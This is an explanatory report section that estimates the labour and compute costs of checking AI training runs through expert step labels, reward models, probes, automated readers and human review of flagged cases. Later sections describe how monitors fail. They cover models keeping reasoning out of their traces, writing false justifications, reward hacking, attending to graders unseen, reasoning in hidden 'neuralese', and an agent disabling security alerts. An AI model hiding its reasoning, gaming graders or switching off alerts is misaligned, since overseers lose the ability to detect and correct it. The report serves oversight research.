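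Zheng and colleagues used fewer solutions and better-qualified people. Their 3,400 solutions were for problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. Three annotators with doctoral-level expertise looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth annotator and then a fifth, and discarded the solution unless three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions this way. The published agreement rates imply an average of 3.5 readings for each solution kept. If each discarded solution took five readings, the team needed an average of about 5.6 expert readings per usable solution.

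A cheaper approach is to insert an error into a correct solution, so that the error's location is known. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors into solutions from PRM800K, producing 83,456 step labels on 6,216 problems. Five volunteers checked 10% of the problems and approved over 92% of the changes. The main drawback, which Pandit and colleagues point out, is that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make by themselves.

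*MedPRMBench* also uses inserted errors, but with far more expert work. Its 86 physicians validated 14,982 candidate questions, and a second physician checked nearly every record. The team excluded 1,600 candidates because the physicians' corrections failed a vote by three language models. In matched experiments, the physicians' review helped a model trained on the labels detect 6.55 percentage points more of the wrong steps and cut false alarms on correct chains from 5.6% to 2.1%. The published set has 113,910 step labels on 6,500 questions.

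According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), other step-level datasets cover questions about images and the actions of web agents.

The labels also show how often solutions with right answers contain reasoning errors. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of such solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest competition problems. The solutions came from open models from 2024 or earlier. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), two language models labelled physics traces by debating each one, and their labels identified a reasoning error in 24 of the 154 traces with right answers. Physicists separately labelled 174 of the study's 237 traces.

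### What the labour costs

Few papers report how long experts take to label reasoning steps. Pandit and colleagues give the clearest figures. Their experts took an average of 90 minutes to grade a competition-level proof and 63 minutes to review it, with the longest taking up to four hours. For their 200 proofs and 1,860 steps, this comes to 510 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

Labeling outside mathematics can be just as slow. In *TRAIL* (2025), annotators took 30 to 40 minutes to mark the errors in one log of an AI agent's work, and four rounds of verification raised the total to 110 to 120 minutes. The reviewers changed fewer than 6% of the entries, so they spent most of the added time confirming labels that were already right. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), medical experts needed about 6 minutes per fact. Their agreement (kappa) rose by about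 0.11 to 0.17 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines, which also takes time.

Pay is even harder to find. Lightman and colleagues describe their labelling process in detail but give no rate, so the wages in the example below are assumptions. The labour follows from a simple formula:

> hours = traces × steps per trace × minutes per step × annotators per step ÷ 60

If three physicians each spent two minutes on every step of 1,000 ten-step medical traces, the work would take 1,000 hours and cost $100,000 at $100 an hour. If the developer discarded 30% of the traces, as Zheng's team did, 1,000 usable ones would cost about $143,000.

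| Example | Steps per trace | Minutes per step | Annotators | Hours for 1,000 traces | Assumed hourly wage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 83 | $30 | $2,500 |
| Medical question | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1,000 | $100 | $100,000 |
| Long medical trace | 100 | 2 | 3 | 10,000 | $100 | $1 million |
| Long competition-level proof | 100 | 16, with review | 1 | 26,667 | $150 | $4 million |

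The formula may underestimate the work of labelling long traces, because a labeller has to remember more earlier steps to judge each new one. Judging larger units can save time. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) divides traces into sections, each covering one sub-task, though it still assigns three annotators and two reviewers to each trace. Stopping at the first error also saves time. The faulty chains in *MedPRMBench* have 9.6 steps on average and the first error comes at about the third, but a labeller still has to read every correct chain to the end.

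None of this makes it practical to label a whole training run. At the rate for ten-step medical questions, labelling all 5.3 million of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's episodes would take about 2,900 person-years.

### Process reward models

Step labels can be used to check many more traces if they train a process reward model, a language model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score a whole solution, so three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.16. The labels are collected once, and each new trace then needs only one forward pass of the reward model. If the reward model were as large as the invented 200-billion-parameter model, scoring a million traces of 1,000 tokens each would take less than 0.002% of the training compute.

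A reward model trained on one subject may be of little use in another. In *MedPRMBench*, models trained on mathematics missed most clinical errors. A model trained on the medical labels did much better, but still missed nearly half of omitted necessary steps and about a third of omitted safety checks. The labels may also become outdated as the main model changes during training. Lightman's team retrained its reward model between its ten rounds of data collection.

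### Rollouts in place of experts

Many automatic methods replace the expert with a known final answer. With Monte Carlo rollouts, a model continues the solution several times from each step, and a program counts how often it succeeds:

> step score = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ all continuations

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used eight continuations per step and accepted a step if any of them succeeded. A ten-step trace therefore needs 80 continuations. Generating the continuations with the invented model would take about 0.06% of its training compute for a million such traces of 1,000 tokens each, and about 7% for a million traces of 100 steps and 10,000 tokens each.

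Binary search reduces the number of continuations. The program tests the middle step, then the middle of whichever half should contain the first error, and so on. For 100 steps, this takes about seven tests instead of 100. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) cites earlier work showing that identifying the first error is enough to train a reward model effectively.

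The bigger problem is that a rollout measures whether the model reaches the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. In the ward example, a capable model continuing from step 3 may correct the number of remaining patients to 12 and reach 760 mg, so the wrong step gets a good label. On a hard problem, the model may fail from a sound step, which then gets a bad label. And if a model picks the longest option on an exam where that works, its continuations will keep reaching the right answer, so rollouts would give good labels to the reasoning that an explanation-based check should catch.

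Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained reward models on labels from different sources and measured how well each one found the first error in Zheng's test set. The F1 score in the table balances accuracy on faulty and sound solutions. The last column shows how often the final answer was right when the reward model chose among eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answer when choosing from eight |
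|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, with less than a third of the data. Rollout labels were the worst, even though they covered the same solutions as the judge's labels. The human labels covered different solutions, so comparing them with the other two is less reliable.

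The order reverses in the last column because choosing among eight solutions is scored on whether the answer is right, however the model reached it. A developer who looked only at that column would have picked the worst labels for checking reasoning. The differences in that column are also small, and a majority vote among the eight solutions beat all three, at 66.2%.

Right answers with faulty reasoning are the most informative cases for explanation-based checks. A reward model trained on PRM800K found the error in 38.2% of these cases, compared with 3.8% for one trained on an older set of rollout labels.

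### Model judges and agreement filtering

A language model can also label each step of a trace directly, without a known answer. If the invented model read 1,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 more per trace, judging a million traces would take about 0.003% of its training compute. Smaller models may judge well enough for some tasks. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best inexpensive open models matched frontier judges at passing or failing whole proofs, at 1–10% of the cost. Requiring several judgements to be unanimous made verdicts more precise, while taking a majority vote caught more cases.

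Locating an error in a proof is harder than judging whether the whole proof is correct. On the competition proofs that Pandit and colleagues collected, GPT-5 caught 79% of wrong steps and accepted 94% of correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 44% of wrong steps and Llama-3.3-70B only 10%, because weak judges accept almost every step. Newer models probably do better, but a developer should measure how many errors a judge catches before relying on it.

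Agreement filtering keeps a solution only if the judge and the rollouts both place the first error at the same step. Zhang and colleagues kept about 40% of their data this way. The resulting reward model found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. The method saves only training data, since the developer still has to produce both kinds of label and then discards most of them. The discarded solutions probably include many of the hard cases where an expert would be most useful.

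In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025), a reward model trained on 40,000 carefully selected examples also outperformed models trained on 200,000 to 500,000 automatically labelled ones.

### Reference solutions, information scores and formal checks

Experts can also write one reference solution per question for a model to use in checking traces. *SPARE* (2025) has a model compare every step of a trace with the reference steps and explain its judgements, all in a single pass. The expert's work per question stays the same however many traces are checked, so in a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, one reference would serve all 16 attempts at a question. The model may mark down a valid solution for taking a different route from the reference, which is the bias that Lightman's team wanted to avoid in its labellers.

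*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses physicians' reference steps more simply:

> reasoning score = expert steps found in the model's rationale ÷ all expert steps

This detects omissions, but a rationale that contained every expert step and one dangerous falsehood would still get full marks.

Information-based scores avoid generating continuations. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how much a step raises the model's probability of the right answer, compared with several wrong ones:

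> step score = change in log probability of the right answer − average change in log probability of the wrong answers

Suppose step 1 in the ward example raises the probability of 760 from 10% to 40% and lowers that of 700, the only wrong answer tested, from 30% to 15%. The step's score is then ln(4) − ln(0.5), or about 2.1. Compared with eight rollouts per step, the method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens. Reward models trained on its labels also scored higher on Song's test, with 58.8 points against 38.8. Scores for the earliest steps were noisy, so the team also tried using rollouts for those steps, which reduced the time saving to 70%. Like rollouts, these scores measure progress towards a known answer, and a shortcut that gives the answer away would score very well.

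Formal checkers can test whether reasoning steps are true. The method in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step of a logic problem into a separate logical statement, and the program Z3 checks whether it follows. For simple mathematics, the method uses the proof checker Isabelle. A program can also check plans by testing whether each move is legal and whether the plan reaches its goal. These checks need little computing and no expert for each trace. But they depend on an accurate translation into formal language, and there is no complete set of formal rules for reading a chest X-ray.

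### Work beyond the labellers' own ability

Judging a solution is usually easier than producing one, so experts can label some work that they could not have done themselves. But when Zheng and colleagues' doctoral-level annotators were unsure how to solve a problem, they became hesitant, which made them slower and less accurate. Even after the team gave them reference solutions, the first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the faulty solutions to the hardest problems, compared with 67% for grade-school problems.

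Pandit and colleagues also supplied official solutions and let their annotators use the internet, mathematical software and language models. With this help, people can still label competition proofs, in about two and a half hours each. There is much less evidence that they can do this for research problems, which have no official solution to compare with.

Labelling rules can hide how hard a step is to check. *VersaPRM* (2025) tells the labeller to mark a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort. A correct step that is too advanced for the labeller then gets the same label as a false one, and a model trained on such labels might learn to avoid good arguments that are hard to follow. Requiring several experts to agree does not solve this, because they may all reject the same unfamiliar argument or miss the same subtle mistake.

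*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) instead lets its judges abstain if they lack the expertise or find a proof too convoluted. It flags fewer than 3% of its proofs as uncertain. A developer could record the share of uncertain cases for each subject and checkpoint. If that share rose during training, the judges would be able to assess less of the model's work, and the remaining labels would increasingly come from easier cases.

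## Probes and automated readers

Experts cannot label every episode in a training run, so a developer who wants to check them all needs methods that don't require a person to review each one. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, while an automated reader evaluates the written trace. Both need little computing compared with training, but false alarms can create a lot of review work, and neither method captures everything that led to an answer.

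### A linear probe

For each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

> probability = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_D h_D + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *D* is the length of that list, *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the illustrative model has 16,000 activations per layer, the probe needs 16,000 multiplications and about as many additions, or 3.2 × 10⁴ FLOPs per token. The forward pass that produces the activations takes 4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, about 12 million times as many. Probing every token of 5.3 million episodes, each 32,768 tokens long, would take about as much computing as 14 forward passes on 1,000-token prompts.

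Copying the activations out of the model also takes little time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that copying them from one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model caused no measurable delay when the model processed one prompt at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it processed eight at once.

The probe gives one score per token, so the tester has to combine the scores for a whole trace. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of doing this on Llama-3.3-70B, with probes for detecting conversations that could lead to serious harm. Averages over all the tokens worked best. Using only the last token worked consistently badly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

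These savings depend on reading the activations while the model is running anyway. Storing one layer's activations for all 5.3 million episodes would take about 5.6 petabytes at two bytes per number. A tester who thinks of a new probe after the run must put the traces through the model again unless the activations were stored. Doing this for the full set would take about 0.3% of the training compute.

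### Examples and refitting

A probe learns its weights from contrasting examples. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) averaged a model's activations separately over prompts that resembled tests and prompts that resembled ordinary use, then used the difference between the two averages as the weights. Repeating this across six datasets and 80 layers produced 480 probes. The paper compared them with random probes and with simple rules based on features such as prompt length, because a probe can appear to work when it is only detecting something irrelevant.

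For the X-ray question, a tester would need examples where the model relied on the length of the options and examples where it did not. The tester could get rough labels by changing the length of the options and rerunning the model, since an answer that changes with the length probably depended on it. Having physicians judge the reasoning in 1,000 ten-step traces instead would cost about $100,000 under the assumptions used for expert labels.

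Synthetic examples cost less. McKenzie's team asked GPT-4o to write them, but the first examples relied too much on particular words. The team then had GPT-4o invent varied situations before writing requests in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could recognise too easily. The probe improved when the team added 32 examples from the kind of data it would be used on, and with more of them it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

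Probes may need refitting as the model changes. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), most of the computing goes into generating the model's responses. Researchers do this once per model and dataset, then reuse the activations for many probes. Having the invented model process 10,000 existing traces of 1,000 tokens at each of 50 checkpoints would take less than 0.001% of its training compute. The labels may take more work. The label "this text describes a dangerous situation" stays valid at every checkpoint, but "the model relied on option length here" may not.

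### False alarms

When McKenzie's team allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language-model reader found 55%. Suppose a probe performed as well as that best probe on 5.3 million training episodes, of which one in 10,000 contained a shortcut. It would find about 230 of the 530 shortcuts and raise about 53,000 false alarms. Reviewing the false alarms at ten minutes each would take almost five person-years.

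The actual rate of false alarms can also exceed the rate the tester intended. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports a setting with a 10% limit where the probe raised false alarms on 18.7% of harmless cases. In another setting, the researchers set no threshold because they had only 23 independent harmless cases. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent harmless cases with no false alarms, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%.

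In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes and readers on the same responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They set each threshold to give 1% false alarms on one set of data, then measured the results on another. AUROC in the table is the chance that a method scores a random harmful response higher than a random safe one.

| Method | AUROC | Harmful responses found | Actual false alarms |
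|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% |
| Probe, rolling average | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% |
| Reader, 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| Reader, Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% |

The rolling probe and the fine-tuned reader found the same share of harmful responses, but the probe raised 34 times as many false alarms. On 5.3 million harmless episodes, that would mean about 350,000 extra alarms, or 32 person-years of review at ten minutes each. A developer who sent every alarm straight to people would save very little compute by choosing the probe, because running a 7-billion-parameter reader once on every episode would take only about 0.01% of the invented model's training compute.

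### Reading a dictionary or asking for a description

A feature dictionary works like a large set of probes fitted without labels. Computing one million features takes a million times as much computation as one probe, or 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, which is 8% of the forward pass. A tester who needs only a hundred features can often compute just those, although in some dictionaries which features are active depends on all the values.

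Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes using a dictionary during training. The company used contrasting examples to find features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). It periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. A Claude-based program sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. Researchers then reviewed the most worrying clusters.

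A threshold that flags 1% of transcripts per feature can still flag a large share overall. With 100 unrelated features, about 63% of transcripts would exceed the threshold for at least one. Real features overlap, so the share would be lower, but each extra concept adds sorting work for the tester as well as computing.

Activation-to-text tools describe activations in ordinary language. Anthropic made one, which it calls an activation verbalizer, by training an earlier version of the model being examined to summarize what the activations at one token represent. The company warns that the tool may invent details. Anthropic is more confident in a concept that recurs across several tokens, so a careful tester needs several descriptions.

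Each description requires the tool to generate text. If the tool is as large as the illustrative model and writes 50 tokens, one description takes at least 2 × 10¹³ FLOPs, or 50 times as much compute as the forward pass for the token it describes. Describing every token of all 5.3 million long episodes would take about 15% of the training compute. Describing a few tokens in traces that another check has flagged is much more practical.

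### The computing for an automated reader

The model runs about one forward pass for each token it writes. A reader of the same size needs one forward pass per token to read the trace, so reading it once adds about as many operations as generating it. For other readers, the ratio is:

> reading ÷ generation = (reader's parameters ÷ model's parameters) × (tokens read + samples × tokens written) ÷ tokens in the trace

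The formula counts only active parameters. The tokens written are the reader's reasoning and verdict, and the number of samples is how many times the reader produces them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses a similar formula with prices per token, and averages five samples for some of its readers. If the developer checks only some of the traces, the ratio is multiplied by the fraction checked.

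Suppose a reader with 20 billion active parameters reads a 10,000-token trace from the illustrative model and writes five verdicts of 500 tokens each. Reading the trace and writing the verdicts then takes 12.5% (0.1 × 12,500 ÷ 10,000) of the computing used to generate the trace. Checking a random 5% of traces this way takes about 0.6% of the computing used to generate all of them.

An automated reader can read many more tokens than the trace contains. If it checks the agent after each of 100 equally long steps and rereads everything so far each time, it reads about 50 times the trace's length. Showing it only the newest step avoids the rereading, but it may then miss a fault that is visible only across several steps.

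The table compares the methods on 5.3 million episodes of 32,768 tokens each. It leaves out the readers' written verdicts and the extra compute for attention.

| Check | FLOPs per token of trace | Share of forward pass | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear probe | 3.2 × 10⁴ | 0.000008% | Less than a billionth |
| Dictionary of one million features | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 8% | 0.02% |
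| Reader with 20 billion parameters | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10% | 0.03% |
| Reader with 200 billion parameters | 4 × 10¹¹ | 100% | 0.3% |
| 50-token description of every token | 2 × 10¹³ | 5,000% | 15% |

### Does a larger reader find more?

A larger automated reader may do no better than a smaller one at relatively simple classification. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies written content rules, compares versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both had an F1 score of 82.9% on one moderation test, and on another the smaller version scored 79.9% and the larger 79.3%. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than either version, according to the report.

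Training can also make up for a reader's smaller size. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter reader fine-tuned for the task was among the best, alongside prompted readers with 27 and 70 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter readers did worse than the probe, which used about a millionth of the computing of the larger readers. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which a probe with 5,377 parameters beat several language models used as readers.

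Capability matters more when the reader has to work out what went wrong. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used OpenAI's models to look for faults in real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 was better than o3, and o3 better than o1, at both finding faults and judging their severity. Letting the same model think longer also made its severity ratings more accurate, but the effect was smaller. This fits the results for proofs, where weak judges accepted almost every step. An explanation-based check resembles these tasks more than content moderation, so a small reader that does well on moderation tests may still judge reasoning poorly.

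Developers can combine the methods by running a probe on every case and a reader on selected ones. McKenzie's team sent cases with middling probe scores to a reader, then averaged the probe's and reader's scores. This worked better than either method alone for the same amount of computing. However, half of the team's test cases were high-stakes, so a middling score meant the probe was uncertain. When only one episode in 10,000 is faulty, almost all episodes with middling scores are sound, and the tester would do better to send the reader the episodes with the highest scores.

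*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives an idea of how much engineering can reduce the computing needed. Anthropic's improved system for screening conversations used a fortieth of the computing of its baseline classifier and refused only 0.05% of real traffic. At that false alarm rate, 5.3 million episodes would produce about 2,700 false alarms. But the system looks for harmful content, which is probably easier to recognise than a bad reason for a correct answer.

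### Choosing what to read

An automated reader finds more faults with the same amount of computing if it starts with the cases most likely to contain them. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Reading those conversations first would roughly halve the reading needed per violation found. Most training episodes have no user whose mood could worsen, so the developer needs another signal to decide which of them to read first.

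OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) uses logistic classifiers and reasoning models to select valuable data for safety evaluation. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text, and a logistic classifier applies the same formula as a linear probe to that list. The name suggests a loop in which a reasoning model judges some conversations, and the classifier is trained on those judgements and then selects more conversations to judge.

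Suppose an automated reader judged a random sample of 10,000 traces from a million, then read the 10,000 that a classifier trained on those judgments ranked highest. It would read only 2% of the traces. The developer would still need an embedding of every trace, but a small model can compute those. Rare faults are harder to find this way. If a shortcut occurs once in 10,000 traces, the first sample would contain only one example on average, so the classifier would have almost nothing to learn from unless the tester already had examples.

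Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview's training without such a filter. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand sampled transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers looked at the summaries and related transcripts. The review found behaviour that occurred in only about 0.01% of episodes.

### What these checks compare with human reasoning

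A probe tests for one concept that somebody chose in advance. The probe itself does not compare the model's reasoning with a person's; whoever chose the concept does that by deciding whether it should be there. A probe for "the longest option" can miss a model that relies on the order of the options. It may also flag sound answers, because a model can represent the fact that one option is longer without using it. To find out whether the concept affected the answer, the tester still has to use patching or edit the prompt.

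A dictionary covers more concepts, including some nobody thought to look for, but someone still has to decide which are suspicious. An activation-to-text tool can describe concepts without a predefined list, though its descriptions may be wrong.

An automated reader comes closer to the comparison a physician would make. It can follow an argument, compare it with a reference solution and flag a step for reasons that nobody specified in advance. But it assesses only what the model wrote, and the model may have reached its answer some other way.

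### How much the trace reveals

A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much reasoning it can do before writing the next token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that long chains of reasoning therefore have to pass through the written trace. This is a good reason to trust traces more on hard problems. On easier ones, the model can work out the answer internally, so the trace need not reflect its reasoning.

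The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. The trainees who highlighted evidence in medical exam questions took about 3 minutes per response. Medicine and mathematics are hard to compare, but a frontier model may well answer the medical questions without needing any of the reasoning it writes down.

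Models have also become better at controlling what they write. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an OpenAI-led study that told 13 models to change their traces, for example by avoiding certain words. They succeeded in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives later success rates for traces of around 1,000 tokens, which were 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. These tests measure what models can do when told to, and AISI has no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. AISI also found that models still struggle to keep something out of a trace tens of thousands of words long.

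There is some evidence that models leave influences out of their written reasoning without being instructed to. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications. Zaman and Srivastava have since objected that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, other measures rated more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test as faithful. The original figures may therefore exaggerate how misleading traces are, but a reader looking for a shortcut would have less evidence of it if the trace never mentioned it.

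Activations sometimes reveal what a trace leaves out. In a small number of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic found signs in the activations that the model was considering how a grader would score its work, though the traces did not mention this.

Seeing the trace can make an automated reader miss more violations. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the difference or give the number of cases. The reader may have accepted a plausible explanation in the trace. AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. In other studies, traces helped readers find problems that the actions alone did not reveal, so a developer should test its reader with and without them.

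*Monitoring Monitorability* reports OpenAI's tests of ways to keep traces informative. It found that longer traces are generally easier to check, and that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced how easily traces could be checked at the largest scale then available. A developer could also get more informative traces by letting a smaller model reason for longer, though this takes more computing in total. However, OpenAI reports a significant decline in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored.

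OpenAI avoids rewarding models for the content of their reasoning traces, because a model might learn to write acceptable reasoning while still taking shortcuts. The company later discovered that it had accidentally graded traces while training several released models. It found no clear harm but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. As a similar precaution, Anthropic never used feature activations directly as a training signal for Claude Mythos Preview.

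Changes to the models could make traces less useful. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains how a model could send the output of its last layer back to the first, and so keep reasoning without writing anything down. A reader would then have little text to judge. A probe could still read the activations, but someone would have to know what to look for.

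## Human review of flagged cases

An automated reader can get through a million traces with a tiny share of the training compute, but each person reviewing its flags gets through only a few cases an hour. Adding reviewers also takes longer than adding processors to read more traces at once, especially if the reviewers have to be physicians or mathematicians. So once machines do the first reading, how much of a run a developer can check depends mostly on how many flags reach people.

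### One million episodes

Suppose an automated reader checks one million training episodes, of which 0.1% (1,000) contain a real problem. The reader catches 90% of the problems and wrongly flags 1% of the sound episodes. That makes 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, or 10,890 in total. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 5,445 hours, or about three person-years.

Only 8% of the flags are real, although the reader is right about 99% of the time. The reason is that sound episodes outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1:

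> share of flags that are real = p × c ÷ [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

Here *p* is the share of episodes with a real problem, *c* is the share of those problems the reader catches, and *f* is the share of sound episodes it wrongly flags. In the table, *c* is 90%, *f* is 1%, and only *p* varies.

| Episodes with a real problem | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Review hours | Hours per real problem found |
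|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 9,450 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 5,445 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 5,045 | 56 |

When the rate of problems falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the review work falls by only 7%. A developer that fixes most of the faults in its training tasks will still have nearly as many flags to review, and almost all of them will be false alarms.

A second automated stage can remove many false flags before people review them. For the X-ray question, this stage could change the length of the options, rerun the model, and keep the flag only if the answer changed. Ten reruns for each of the 10,890 flags, at 10,000 tokens per rerun, would use about 0.002% of the invented model's training compute.

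Suppose this stage keeps 90% of the real flags and 2% of the false ones. People then review 810 real cases and about 200 false ones, which takes 505 hours.

| What people read | Cases | Real problems among them | Review hours | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Flags from the automated reader | 10,890 | 900 | 5,445 | 100 |
| Flags that survive the second stage | 1,010 | 810 | 505 | 190 |

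The second stage saves 4,940 hours of review but misses another 90 problems. That is about 55 hours saved per missed problem, compared with about 4,900 for the automated reader. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, skipping the second stage costs a developer about $5,500 for each extra problem found.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how similar the problems are. If all 1,000 episodes contain the same shortcut, 810 examples are more than enough to reveal it. But a problem that occurs only once has a 19% chance of remaining undetected after both stages, compared with 10% for the reader alone. Repetition is of limited help, because a reader that accepts a shortcut in one episode will probably accept it in the next.

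The 2% figure may also be too low. Every false flag is a sound episode that one reader has already misjudged, and a second model from the same family could easily make the same mistake. If the second stage kept 20% of the false flags, people would have about 2,800 cases to review and would need 1,400 hours to do it.

### How long a case takes

Adults read ordinary English at about 240 words a minute, and a token is about three quarters of a word. A trace of 10,000 tokens has about 7,500 words, so reading it once takes about 31 minutes. The ten minutes assumed in the earlier examples is only enough to read about 3,200 tokens.

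This is the speed for easy prose. A reviewer of a medical trace also has to answer the question independently and look things up, and a reviewer of an agent's log has to read code and error messages. *TRAIL* still has the best published timing for long agent logs, but its annotators marked every error. A reviewer who only has to confirm or reject one flag should need less time.

| Basis for the time per case | Minutes | Hours for 10,890 flags | Hours for 1,010 flags |
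|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 tokens, read once | 10 | 1,815 | 168 |
| 10,000 tokens, read once | 30 | 5,445 | 505 |
| Agent log, first pass in *TRAIL* | 35 | 6,353 | 589 |
| 32,768 tokens, read once | 102 | 18,500 | 1,720 |
| Agent log in *TRAIL*, with verification | 115 | 20,900 | 1,940 |
| Competition-level proof, graded and reviewed | 153 | 27,800 | 2,580 |

Thirty minutes is reasonable for a single review of a medium-length trace. Two hours is more realistic for the longest episodes or for cases that need a second opinion. At two hours per case, the total rises from 505 hours to about 2,000.

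Showing reviewers only the suspicious passage would cut the work on all 10,890 flags to about 1,100 hours, since a 2,000-token passage takes about six minutes to read. But the reason for a strange action often appears much earlier in the trace. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also covered monitoring notifications. A reviewer who saw only the agent disabling the alerts could have thought it was trying to avoid detection.

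### Reviewers make mistakes too

So far the calculation assumes that people always judge a flag correctly. The physicians in *MedPRMBench*, who agreed with one another 84.7% of the time, give an idea of the real error rate. If they were equally likely to make either kind of mistake and did so independently, each of them was wrong about 8% of the time:

> disagreement = 2 × e × (1 − e), so 15.3% disagreement gives e ≈ 8.35%

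An error rate of 8% matters a great deal when most flags are false. Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are real problems and 9,990 are false. A single reviewer per case would confirm about 825 of the real problems and about 834 of the false flags, so about half of the confirmed cases would be false.

| Review process | Hours | Real problems confirmed | False flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,890 flags, one reviewer | 5,445 | 825 | 834 |
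| The same, with a second reviewer for confirmed cases | 6,275 | 756 | 70 |
| All 10,890 flags, two reviewers and a third if they disagree | 11,700 | 882 | 197 |
| 1,010 flags after the second stage, one reviewer | 505 | 742 | 17 |
| The same 1,010 flags, two reviewers and a third if they disagree | 1,090 | 794 | 4 |

The second automated stage therefore improves the reviewers' results and saves them time. With it, two or three reviewers per case confirm 794 problems in about 1,090 hours. Without it, one reviewer per case confirms only 31 more problems, adds 834 false ones and takes five times as long.

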